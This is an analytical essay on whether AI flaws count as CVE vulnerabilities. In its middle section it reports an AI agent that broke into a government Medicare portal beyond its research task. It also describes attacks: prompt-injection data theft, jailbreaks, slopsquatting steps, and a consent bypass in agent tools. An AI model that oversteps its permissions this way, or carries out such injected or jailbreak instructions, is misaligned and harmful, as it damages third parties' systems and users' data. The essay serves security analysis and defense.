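EchoLeak was serious, but there is no sign that a criminal ever used it. A lack of known attacks often makes it hard to judge how much prompt injection matters. OWASP ranked prompt injection first in the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main risks in software built on language models, published on 4 August 2026. It had also ranked first in earlier editions. But prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

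This was the first edition to check practitioners' opinions against data. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough information to classify 6,639 of them. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of each risk's ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, so first place mostly reflects what practitioners believe.

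OWASP argues that the low count understates the danger because security teams work hard against prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, as seems to have happened with adversarial examples. Vulnerability databases are also a poor record of incidents. They list reported flaws that someone agreed to publish, whether or not an attacker used them, and omit attacks that nobody noticed. An employee who lost data through an attack like EchoLeak might have seen only a broken image in Copilot's answer.

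The ranking is even less informative about jailbreaks, because OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, including input from a legitimate user. The same entry can therefore cover both a stranger stealing files and a user getting the model to give a forbidden answer.

### Does a jailbreak break a security policy?

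The case for calling a jailbreak a vulnerability starts from the policy half of the CVE definition. A developer decides that its model must not help with certain tasks, trains the model to refuse them, and often adds separate filters to catch what the training misses. Someone then deliberately defeats those safeguards. Resilient Cyber's essay calls this the AI equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. The comparison makes sense because an adversary has bypassed a control that enforces a rule.

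Governments can take such a bypass seriously. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon researchers reportedly got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, and the model then found software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. When it announced Fable 5's return on 30 June, it proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS.

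The opposing argument is that the user asked for some text and got it. He was in his own session, he saw nothing that belonged to another user, and the service kept working for everyone else, so none of the three security goals was compromised. Microsoft applies this reasoning in its rewards programme for Copilot, which normally pays nothing for a prompt injection with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems makes a similar division. It rates a prompt injection "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data without any action by that user, but it lists harmful content separately, with no severity ratings.

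The Fable 5 case also gives this side some support. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the work that had caused the alarm. If a person can get the same help elsewhere without a jailbreak, bypassing the safeguard adds little danger. But this finding concerns how much harm a bypass does, and doesn't show that the safeguard held.

The argument that a user "was only in his own session" is strong when a jailbreak produces only text for the user who asked for it, but it fails once the model gives that user access to something that belongs to someone else. Wiley was in his own session too, and his attack still exposed a vulnerability because the site returned other people's belongings.

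The remaining jailbreaks produce output that could harm outsiders, such as the poison instructions. Whether they break a security policy depends on the developer's rule. A rule against swearing applies to every user and only sets the product's tone. But if a developer lets only vetted researchers use a model's hacking skills, a jailbreak that lets anyone else use them looks much more like a breach of access control. A rule against helping anyone make a poison falls between these cases. It exists to protect people, but those people aren't users of the system, and the rule doesn't guard their data.

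Whether a jailbreak is a security problem can depend on what the model has access to, even if the prompt stays the same. A jailbreak that makes a shop's chatbot write something offensive may embarrass the shop. If the chatbot can also look up orders, the same technique might make it show one customer another customer's address, which would be an ordinary leak of private data. GitHub applies this reasoning in its reward rules for Copilot, its coding assistant. It won't pay for a report showing only that outside text can influence Copilot's output, but it may pay if the report demonstrates a concrete effect, such as exposing data from another repository.

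Sorting by consequences in this way may not match the researchers' definitions. For example, getting an application to reveal its hidden instructions is a prompt injection under the definition in *SoK*, because the user's text overrides the developer's. But Microsoft's severity guide specifically excludes it from the vulnerabilities the company recognises.

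## Can a hallucination or a harmful output be a vulnerability if nobody attacks?

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by the source of the harm. A safety failure causes harm during normal use, as when a car's brakes wear out too early, while a security failure involves an adversary who sets out to make the system fail. A car has a security problem if a stranger can turn off its brakes by radio.

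A manufacturer can measure how often brakes wear out and make failures rare enough to accept. Rarity is much less reassuring against an attacker, who may cause the same crash, because once he has found a signal that turns the brakes off, he can send it whenever he likes.

Hallucinations and harmful outputs often involve no outside attacker, but they may still fit the CVE definition of a vulnerability. The first half of the definition requires only that an attacker could use the weakness, and the second half, on violations of a security policy, doesn't mention an attacker. It therefore helps to ask whether each failure harmed a security goal, whether it violated a security policy, and whether there was an adversary.

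| Case | Security goal harmed? | Security policy violated? | Adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a false answer to an honest question | No, unless software stores the answer as fact | No | None |
| A coding model recommends software that doesn't exist | Yes, if an attacker publishes something under that name and a developer installs it | Yes, since a stranger's code runs on the developer's computer | Yes, though the model makes its mistake without him |
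| A model abuses someone or discriminates against them | No | No, though it may break the law or the developer's rules of conduct | None |
| An AI agent breaks into a government website | Yes | Yes | No person intended the break-in |

### A false answer to an honest question

A lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent, and it cites a case that doesn't exist. The lawyer may lose money and reputation, but it is hard to say which security goal was violated. The closest is integrity, but the chatbot added a false sentence to a conversation and didn't alter or destroy any information.

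The answer is less clear when other software acts on the output. If a hospital's AI assistant summarises a consultation and enters an allergy that the patient never mentioned, the medical record loses integrity in NIST's sense, even though the assistant had permission to write there and nobody exploited anything. Few people would call a clerk a security vulnerability for making the same mistake.

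Hallucination is also a matter of degree. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, from a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread, because it isn't the share of all answers that are false. The formula is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

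The rate measures how often, on the questions the model didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer when it should have declined. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in October that this Google model, at its high setting, answered 58% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. So out of 100 questions, it failed to get 42 right and gave wrong answers to about 5 of those.

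Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% in the same comparison, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, had 50%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, two newer OpenAI models.

A low rate doesn't make a model the best source of facts, because a model could score zero by declining every question. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest share of correct answers on the test, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable got about 12% of all questions wrong, more than twice as many as Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone might still prefer Fable if they can check the answers, and Gemini if they can't.

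The figure also depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% and a few hours later listed 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Artificial Analysis's 50% figure for the same model came from a question set that no longer included the easiest questions.

None of this gives a security team a way to decide which wrong outputs are vulnerabilities. A rule that a model must never say anything false would make every model on the list vulnerable, while a rule that it may be wrong no more than 5% of the time is a quality standard. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that vendors and users already expect machine learning systems to make mistakes. They consider a report of one misclassified email nearly useless, but a report that describes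 an easy way past the spam filter valuable. A single false answer is like the misclassified email, and it becomes useful to an attacker only if they can predict it.

### Invented package names

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are code that other people have published on a registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. When a language model writes code, it often includes the command to install these packages, and sometimes the command names a package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the programmer loses a minute or two.

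But anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sets out the attack that this makes possible:

1. The attacker asks popular models programming questions and collects the package names they invent.
2. He publishes malicious packages under those names.
3. A developer later asks a similar question, and a model suggests one of the names.
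4. The install command now works, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

The attacker never contacts the developer or tampers with the model. Publishing is free, and Churilov puts the cost of collecting the names at about $1,160. The attack is called "slopsquatting", a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

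An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if it comes up again in a model's output, because the attacker has to publish a package under that name before the victim asks the question. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how attackers could monitor the output of popular models at scale and register the names that appear most often.

Spracklen and colleagues made the best-known measurement of the problem in *We Have a Package for You!* (USENIX Security 2025). They tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and collected 576,000 code samples. As Churilov reports, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models 21.7%. The study found 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which came from only one model each.

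Churilov put the same set of nearly 40,000 questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. The share of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The lowest rate was practically the same as the lowest in the earlier study. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared. These rates may be slightly too low, because the questions had been public since January 2025 and could have been in the newer models' training data.

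All five models, which come from four different AI companies, invented the same 104 package names, so a single malicious package could reach customers of all four companies. Those names appeared 2,699 times in total, or about 26 times each. Language models pick their words partly at random, but these mistakes evidently still recur often enough to be useful to an attacker. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned the same wrong names from the same tutorials. The registries block some of the names, but when Churilov disclosed an earlier version of the list, PyPI's security team replied that 41 names on it were still open to registration.

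Invented packages are hard to count. Churilov's earlier rates were about a quarter higher, and the biggest reason was that they included correct code in which a real package goes by a different name from the one used to install it. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) studied coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI as poor imitations of well-known projects, so a tool that only checks whether a package exists would accept them.

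Attackers have been slow to register the names that models invent. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's data, people registered only 25 within about six months. At least one of these contained malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. The list of shared names was accidentally public from April to November 2026, yet people registered those names no more often than unpublished ones, though the numbers were too small to reveal anything but a large effect. More worryingly, the models still suggest at least 23 names that once hosted malware, which the registries have since removed.

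Package hallucination meets the conditions for a vulnerability that an ordinary false answer fails. An attacker who can run code on a developer's computer can threaten all three security goals, and any sensible security policy forbids such access. It is less clear which product contains the vulnerability, because the model generated the package's name, the registry's rules allowed a stranger to publish it, and the developer installed it without checking it.

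Attackers did something similar long before language models, by registering names one or two typing errors away from popular packages. Nobody calls a programmer's typing error a vulnerability, but a model's errors recur across many customers, and the model's developer can measure and try to reduce them. The case for holding the product responsible is strongest when a coding agent runs the install command itself, because no person gets a chance to notice the odd name. Public databases list malicious packages, but those entries cover the attacker's code, and the model may keep recommending the name after the registry has deleted the package.

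### Abuse and discrimination without an attacker

Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model ranks women below men with the same experience. Nobody asked for this or tampered with anything. No private data leaks, no stored records change, and the service keeps running. The developer may have promised fairness and the law may require it, but neither is a rule about who may do what with the system. The failure therefore doesn't meet either half of the CVE definition.

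The definition sorts failures by kind, regardless of how much harm they do, so it includes a bug that exposes one customer's shopping list but excludes a model that denies thousands of women a job interview.

Discrimination is also hard to demonstrate in the way that security teams expect. Django's team could confirm its bug by running one demonstration, but one disappointed applicant proves very little. The company would have to submit, say, 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. An unbiased model would put the man ahead in about 500 pairs, give or take 30. If he came out ahead in 620, chance would be a very poor explanation, but no single pair would show the bias.

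Cattell and colleagues describe a spectrum from outputs that a developer can't accept even once to small errors that matter only when an enormous number of them add up. A homework helper that tells a child to hurt herself belongs at the first end, where a single instance is enough reason to act. The hiring model is closer to the other end.

They use Facebook's moderation system to show how difficult the judgement can become. Models and human reviewers apply its complex rules to billions of people. A critic can collect decisions that look damning but reflect only the ordinary error rate. The company can dismiss a valid complaint by claiming that the system is working within its normal limits, a claim outsiders can't check. An independent audit helps only partly, because the auditor may not have examined the group that the model treats badly.

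### An agent that broke in on its own

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal AI agent to research medical spending. An agent is a model that carries out a task by using websites and software itself, and this one lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament.

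Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or deleted anything. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

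The portal had an ordinary vulnerability. Like wiley's search box, it let a visitor send the server a command through a page meant for requests. Services Australia confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI's email, and its staff didn't need to understand language models to repair it. The intruder was a machine with no criminal intent, but that made no difference to the repair, and a threat model has to cover what an intruder can do regardless of motive.

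The agent's behaviour is harder to classify. The task was innocent, so this was not a jailbreak. OpenAI said the model had found the way in by itself, which doesn't sound like a prompt injection either. OpenAI also said the breach was unintentional, according to Reuters as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Even "confused deputy" fits poorly, because the term describes a program that misuses permissions it already has, and nobody had given this agent permission to read the portal's files.

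Under the harm half of the CVE definition, the agent's behaviour doesn't seem to be a vulnerability, since no attacker exploited a weakness in the agent. The policy half fits better, because the behaviour of OpenAI's product led to the violation of a policy that was plainly about security. However, the violated policy protected someone else's website, whereas it would normally protect the flawed product or its users.

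The two problems also need separate fixes. Fixing the portal does not protect other organisations, and the agent had already tried another one that morning. Only OpenAI could find out why a research task had led to a break-in.

### Should every bad output count?

Security teams have good reasons to resist a wide definition. A CVE record tells an administrator that someone could attack a particular product and, usually, which version to install instead. If every false or offensive answer got a record, a popular chatbot would generate more of them in a day than anyone could read. NIST has already cut back its scoring of ordinary flaws after a steep rise in submissions. The word would also stop telling people what to do, because the lawyer with the invented precedent has no patch to install. And security engineers have no special skill in judging whether a hiring model is fair. (Several vendors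 exclude such outputs from their security programmes.)

The main reply is that victims and the people who respond to failures need a record whatever the cause. Often they can't tell the cause at first. Suppose an assistant gives an employee an incorrect bank account number for a supplier, and the payment goes to the wrong account. The assistant may have invented the number, or it may have followed an instruction hidden in a fraudster's email. The employee's complaint would be the same in both cases. If the company records only attacks, it may discard the evidence it needs to determine whether an attack occurred.

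The Medicare breach shows how long a failure can stay hidden from its victim. According to Information Age, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, nearly 12 weeks after the break-in. The Australian government has since accepted a recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny, to consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". That wording would not require anyone to prove that a vulnerability exists before reporting what an agent did.

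This is a strong argument for keeping records, but it doesn't show that every recorded incident is a vulnerability. An incident is something that happened, while a vulnerability is a lasting weakness that could lead to more incidents. A hospital can log every false entry its AI assistant makes without claiming that an attacker could exploit each one.

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate system, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, with its own public list modelled on CVE and an independent panel to settle disputes between vendors and the people who report flaws. Developers would publish each model's purpose and limits, and the panel would judge reports against that statement. The system would cover the biased hiring model, at least if its developer had promised fair rankings. But this also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. The statement could grow as people find common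 uses that the developer hadn't foreseen, which should help somewhat. Even then, an ordinary hallucination might not qualify, because Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as *unexpected* behaviour, and people expect a language model to get some facts wrong.

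## When does an AI flaw get a CVE number?

Much routine vulnerability handling depends on CVE numbers. Scanning tools look up a product's version to see which numbered flaws affect it, and NVD lists only flaws that have a number. US rules require civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, and Spring and colleagues explain that people usually take "known" to mean "in NVD". A serious AI flaw without a number may therefore never reach the people who would deal with it.

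The vendor usually decides whether a flaw gets a CVE number. The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope best fits the flaw gets the first chance to assign one, and that CNA is often the company that makes the product. The CNA must follow the CVE Program's CNA Operational Rules.

### The clauses that matter for AI

Clause 4.2.3 bars a CNA from basing its decision solely on the type of technology, and its examples include cloud services, AI and machine learning. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024) list this neutrality among the significant changes to the rules. A vendor acting as a CNA therefore can't refuse or assign a CVE number solely because a flaw involves AI.

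The other relevant clauses apply to every kind of product. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY a choice.

| Clause | What it provides | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2 | Behaviour without a security impact is not a vulnerability | SHOULD |
| 4.1.6 | Getting past detection that is imperfect by nature is not a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw | SHOULD |
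| 4.1.8 | A product that someone has altered to make it malicious can count as a vulnerability | MAY |
| 4.1.9, 4.2.11, 4.2.12 | Flaws that a vendor can fix independently get separate numbers; if the CNA can't tell, they get one | SHOULD |
| 4.2.13 | Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number | MUST |
| 4.2.14 | If a flaw comes from another product's functions or specification, each vulnerable product gets its own number where a secure way to use them exists, and all share one where none exists | MUST |
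| 4.4.3 | A CNA that can't decide after an honest effort assigns a number | SHOULD |

Since most of these are recommendations, two CNAs can treat the same flaw differently without either of them breaking the rules.

Under clause 4.2.7, a CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a complete fix for prompt injection is no reason to refuse one. Under 4.2.10, a CNA should not assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. That rule alone would probably exclude flaws in the internal OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

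### Four cases

The analysis below is based on the text of the rules and is not a ruling by the CVE Program. A CNA could reasonably decide some of these cases differently, and a few real records suggest that some CNAs have.

A plain jailbreak, such as getting poison instructions from a chatbot by telling it a story, probably doesn't qualify for a CVE number. Clause 4.1.2 requires a security impact, which can be a violation of security policy, but it doesn't settle whether the developer's rule against poisons is such a policy. Clause 4.1.6 weighs against a number, because refusal training and content filters stop most forbidden requests but miss some, so defeating them looks much like bypassing imperfect detection. A researcher could invoke the exception for "fundamentally ineffective" techniques, arguing that persistent users keep finding ways past refusals. But by that argument almost every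 chatbot would need a number, and an administrator would learn nothing from it.

At least one flaw of this kind has a number anyway. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4399* (2026) covers a flaw in Millie, a chatbot made by 1millionbot. A user could ask a question that included an instruction for the model to carry out if the answer was "true". Millie then gave out prohibited information or did tasks outside its purpose. The harm in the record is that outsiders can use the chatbot in ways its owner never intended. A CNA unsure how to classify this could cite clause 4.4.3 and assign a number because of that doubt.

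An evaded spam or malware classifier is close to the standard example for clause 4.1.6, but the exceptions matter more for classifiers than for jailbreaks. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-60086* describes a flaw in the prompt-injection filter of PraisonAI, software for building AI agents. Before version 4.6.78, the filter blocked only threats that it rated "critical", which required at least three families of detectors to match at once. Text that used only one or two attack techniques was rated "high" and passed through to the model. A CVE number makes sense here because a programmer can identify and correct that mistake, even though the corrected filter will still miss some injections.

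CVE-2019-20634, an early case, was less clear-cut. Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers. An attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of the filter's model and use it to learn which kinds of email scored well. Under the present rules, evading the filter would probably not qualify for a CVE number, but the leak of its scores might, because Proofpoint could stop including them in headers without improving the model's spam detection.

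The attack on Gmail's file sorter is harder to classify. It misled the model so often that someone could call the check fundamentally ineffective, but the rules set no failure rate at which a check counts as ineffective.

Clause 4.1.6 is less of an obstacle when the model controls a login, because the model decides who gets in. Spring and colleagues mention CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, Apple's face-recognition login. Apple gave few details, but it described the fix as "improving Face ID machine learning models". A flaw can evidently get a CVE number even when the vendor fixes it by changing a model.

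A backdoored model contains a hidden weakness that someone put there on purpose. For example, an attacker can add doctored pictures to the training data so that the finished classifier mislabels any picture containing a small yellow square. Clause 4.1.8 allows a CVE number for a product modified in this way, which would let users check whether they had the bad file and replace it. However, clause 4.1.7 forbids numbers for general-purpose malicious code. A tampered copy of a respected model fits 4.1.8 well, but a model that a stranger built as a trap and uploaded under his own name looks more like malware, as do the malicious packages that attackers publish under invented names.

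Prompt injection in an agent often has the strongest claim to a CVE number, because the attacker gains unauthorized access. GCVE's *CWE-1427* page includes CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track tasks. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record lists affected and corrected versions, as Django's does. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-3578* (2025) describes how a logged-in user of the product Aidex could misuse its chatbot to list other users' credentials and create or modify accounts.

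It is harder to say how many CVE numbers prompt injection should have. All these products are vulnerable because of the way language models handle text, so clause 4.2.14 seems to apply. David C's view that prompt injection may never be fully preventable suggests that there is no secure way to use a language model. In that case, every affected product would share one number, which an administrator couldn't act on. But he also advises developers to limit what a model can do, and a developer who follows that advice may have a reasonably secure design. Each product built without such limits would then get its own number. A CNA that can't tell whether a secure way exists should also assign separate numbers. In practice, EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw each have their own number.

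Jailbreaks raise a similar question under clause 4.2.13. Suppose the same prompt works on the same model in a hundred products. The clause requires those products to share one CVE number if they share the vulnerable code, but it doesn't specify whether a model's weights count as code.

### Numbering the algorithm or the model

In 2020, Spring and colleagues asked what would happen under a more ambitious approach, in which flaws in learning algorithms themselves had CVE numbers. As a test case, they checked VU#425163 against the CVE rules then in force. VU#425163 is CERT/CC's note on classifiers trained by gradient descent, and it has a CERT/CC number but no CVE number. All four authors worked at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC.

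Spring and colleagues first needed a vendor who could confirm the flaw. Nobody owns gradient descent, whereas a standards body maintains MD5, the flawed fingerprinting method that has a CVE number. They then needed a security policy that the flaw could violate, and proposed one based on error rates. If a company accepts that its classifier will get 5% of ordinary inputs wrong, an attacker who can supply unlimited rare, difficult inputs violates the policy by pushing the error rate far above 5%. This policy is better than "label every picture correctly", though they admit that security analysts find statistical policies hard to reason about.

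They also had to decide how many CVE numbers to assign. Small rounding errors in decimal arithmetic sometimes cause vulnerabilities, but programmers know how to handle such arithmetic safely, so each program that handles it carelessly gets its own number. Researchers knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, however, so the rules pointed to one number shared by all systems trained that way.

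Read literally, the rules seemed to entitle the note to a CVE number, but several people at CERT/CC disagreed when Spring and colleagues discussed it with them. They were uneasy that the algorithm had no owner, and they pointed out that many models never receive input from an attacker. They also worried about organisations whose policies require them to fix every numbered flaw promptly, because the only known remedy was to surround the model with other protections. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation. Clause 4.1.6 of the present rules would weaken the case for a number, at least for malware detectors and similar systems.

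Most of the practical trouble would come after the number was assigned:

- Security teams would struggle to find the affected products. Vendors rarely reveal which learning algorithm a product uses, and some would call it a trade secret. A number could exist for years without anyone matching it to a system in use.
- The severity score would come out at 10.0, the maximum, because the scorer has to assume a reasonable worst case and somebody might use the algorithm to drive a car. The authors doubted that this was a sensible score.
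- Researchers and vendors would clash over timing. Machine learning researchers tend to publish attacks without warning anybody, while security teams expect private notice and time to prepare a fix.

The paper still found some value in the idea, because a shared identifier might at least have started a conversation between researchers and the engineers who ran machine learning systems. Researchers published more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples between 2014 and 2020, but those engineers often didn't hear about the results.

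Spring and colleagues' second proposal was to assign CVE numbers to flaws in individual trained models. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two models that detect people in pictures. Anyone could download versions of both models, so Spring and colleagues invented an identifier for the flaw, "CVE-tee". Advice about gradient descent has to be general, but an operator who reads about CVE-tee could switch to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools them is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

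Assigning CVE numbers to models would suit administrators better than assigning them to algorithms, because administrators can look for a model file. But people copy and retrain popular models, and tracking every descendant of a flawed one would be laborious. Almost every model would also have an unresolved CVE, because an attacker who knew a model's defences could still defeat it. Two years before ChatGPT appeared, Spring and colleagues expected at most a few hundred new numbers a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019. They also feared that researchers would stop sharing models if they saw a CVE number as discrediting.

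### The case for numbering only the surrounding software

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against giving AI models CVE numbers in almost all cases. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes software for running models, would instead give the numbers to that kind of software and to the applications built with it. The paper sorts proposed model CVEs into three groups. The first is bugs in surrounding software. The second is supply chain problems, such as tampered weights, for which it prefers checks on where a file came from. The third is statistical behaviour that all models share, such as memorising training data or mislabelling adversarial examples.

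NVIDIA compares an attack on a model to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses carefully chosen queries to extract data from a database one bit at a time. The database answers each query as designed, and the fault lies with the application that let the attacker send it. NVIDIA argues that a model responding to a hostile prompt is likewise doing normal inference, and that the application should have controlled access or caught the prompt.

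The paper proposes two questions for any suggested model CVE: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. In nearly every case, the paper's answer to both is no. The one exception is deliberate poisoning that plants a repeatable backdoor in particular weights, because people can identify and track those weights. Even then, it argues that supply chain checks are often a better tool.

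This argument has some gaps. NVIDIA describes the CVE definition as requiring harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, but omits the part about security policies. The comparison with SQL injection works only if the application's developer could have prevented the attack, and language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. And "the model did what its training led it to do" is a weak defence, because CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from code or data.

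The second question is still a good practical test. The CVE number for MD5 was useful because people could switch to a different method. If gradient descent had one, people would look for a replacement that doesn't exist.

CVE-2026-78379, published in August 2026, is a good example of the kind of CVE number NVIDIA favours. It concerns Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's package of tools for AI agents, and appears in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing. One tool, `python_repl`, runs Python code on the computer that hosts the agent after a person consents. Another, `batch`, calls other tools and passes on the named settings it receives. Before version 0.8.5, an attacker could write a prompt that made the agent send a setting called `non_interactive_mode` through `batch`. This bypassed the consent request and let the attacker run any Python code on that computer.

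The mistake closely resembles Django's `_connector` bug, and users fix it in the same ordinary way, by upgrading the package to 0.8.5. The upgrade doesn't retrain a model, because the package only supplies tools. A model that would follow the attacker's text before the upgrade may well still follow it afterwards, but it can no longer use this bug to skip the consent request.

### What the CVE Program has advised

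Clause 4.4.4 obliges the CVE Program to consider changing its rules if a consensus develops about a "vulnerability-like" issue. Consensus on AI has been slow to form. In spring 2024, according to the CVE Program (2024), board members held a workshop where they sorted examples of AI "vulnerabilities" and tried to decide which ones were vulnerabilities. An AI Working Group followed in August. By January 2025 the group had survey results on the subject, which the CVE Program (2025) called "surprisingly mixed".

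The group published a blog post, "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities", on 18 February 2025, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). Keller summarises the group's early thinking in *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran. In that summary, a prompt injection that only gets past detection generally shouldn't receive a number, but one that leads to a familiar security weakness, such as exposed personal data or hidden functions, can. This agrees with the most natural reading of clauses 4.1.2 and 4.1.6.

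By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. It covered prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models, a view close to NVIDIA's. The board was still discussing whether to issue the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, according to CVE Program minutes. There is no sign that the group has published it since. In April 2026, CWE was still citing the February 2025 post. The CVE Program (2026) held a large online forum that July, but it was about AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software.

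### When the vendor says no

In the meantime, vendors have written their own policies. As the CNA for its own products, OpenAI (2025) set out its policy on 20 November 2025. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses", although it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities", and asks people to report them through separate channels.

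This exclusion is probably compatible with clause 4.2.3, because it depends on the kind of harm and not simply on the presence of AI. The policy's treatment of server-side issues may matter more. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs, if it can fix them without any action by users. Microsoft also fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, but still assigned it a number. Under OpenAI's policy, a flaw that allowed a similar theft of data through ChatGPT would usually not get one, even though it plainly harms confidentiality.

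Keller observes that seven ChatGPT flaws that might leak personal data are of a type that typically gets no CVE number, which he attributes to the lack of a discrete defect to patch. OpenAI's practice on server-side issues would be enough to rule out CVE numbers for these flaws, whatever their cause.

A reasonable argument for this practice is that administrators can't update ChatGPT themselves. But a customer whose data leaked last month may still need to know about it. The rules recommend that a CNA disclose a vulnerability and give it a CVE number if it could cause significant harm *or* if other people need to act, so a serious leak qualifies even when customers have nothing to install.

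A vendor's refusal isn't necessarily final. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to number it, or has announced in advance that it won't number flaws of that type, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign a number within 72 hours. If the flaw isn't yet public and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the dispute procedure. Under the rules, at least, OpenAI's policy doesn't stop another CNA from assigning a number.

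Few other systems catalogue flaws that fall outside CVE. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts submissions and gives each one an identifier. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities in it, all dated 2022 or 2023, and ten reports of concrete incidents, two of them from 2025. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes separate identifiers for safety hazards, in the form ASH-2025-0023, preferably managed by a central body. Without such a body, it suggests that the companies building AI systems issue the numbers, though it says this would likely lead to overlapping identifiers and confusion about what each hazard affects.

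### Thousands of AI CVEs, or thirteen

Published counts of AI-related CVEs differ greatly. The security company Trend Micro counted 6,086 for 2018 to 2025, an average of about 760 a year. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* counted 13 for part of 2025. The difference in periods explains very little of the gap.

Counts of AI vulnerabilities differ mostly because people define the term differently. A count of every flaw in AI-related software would include the memory error in TensorFlow, the consent bypass in Amazon's agent tools and the flaw in Face ID. A count of only attacks that work through a model's input would exclude the TensorFlow bug, which is an ordinary memory error. A count of only flaws that the vendor repaired by changing a model would include just the Face ID flaw.

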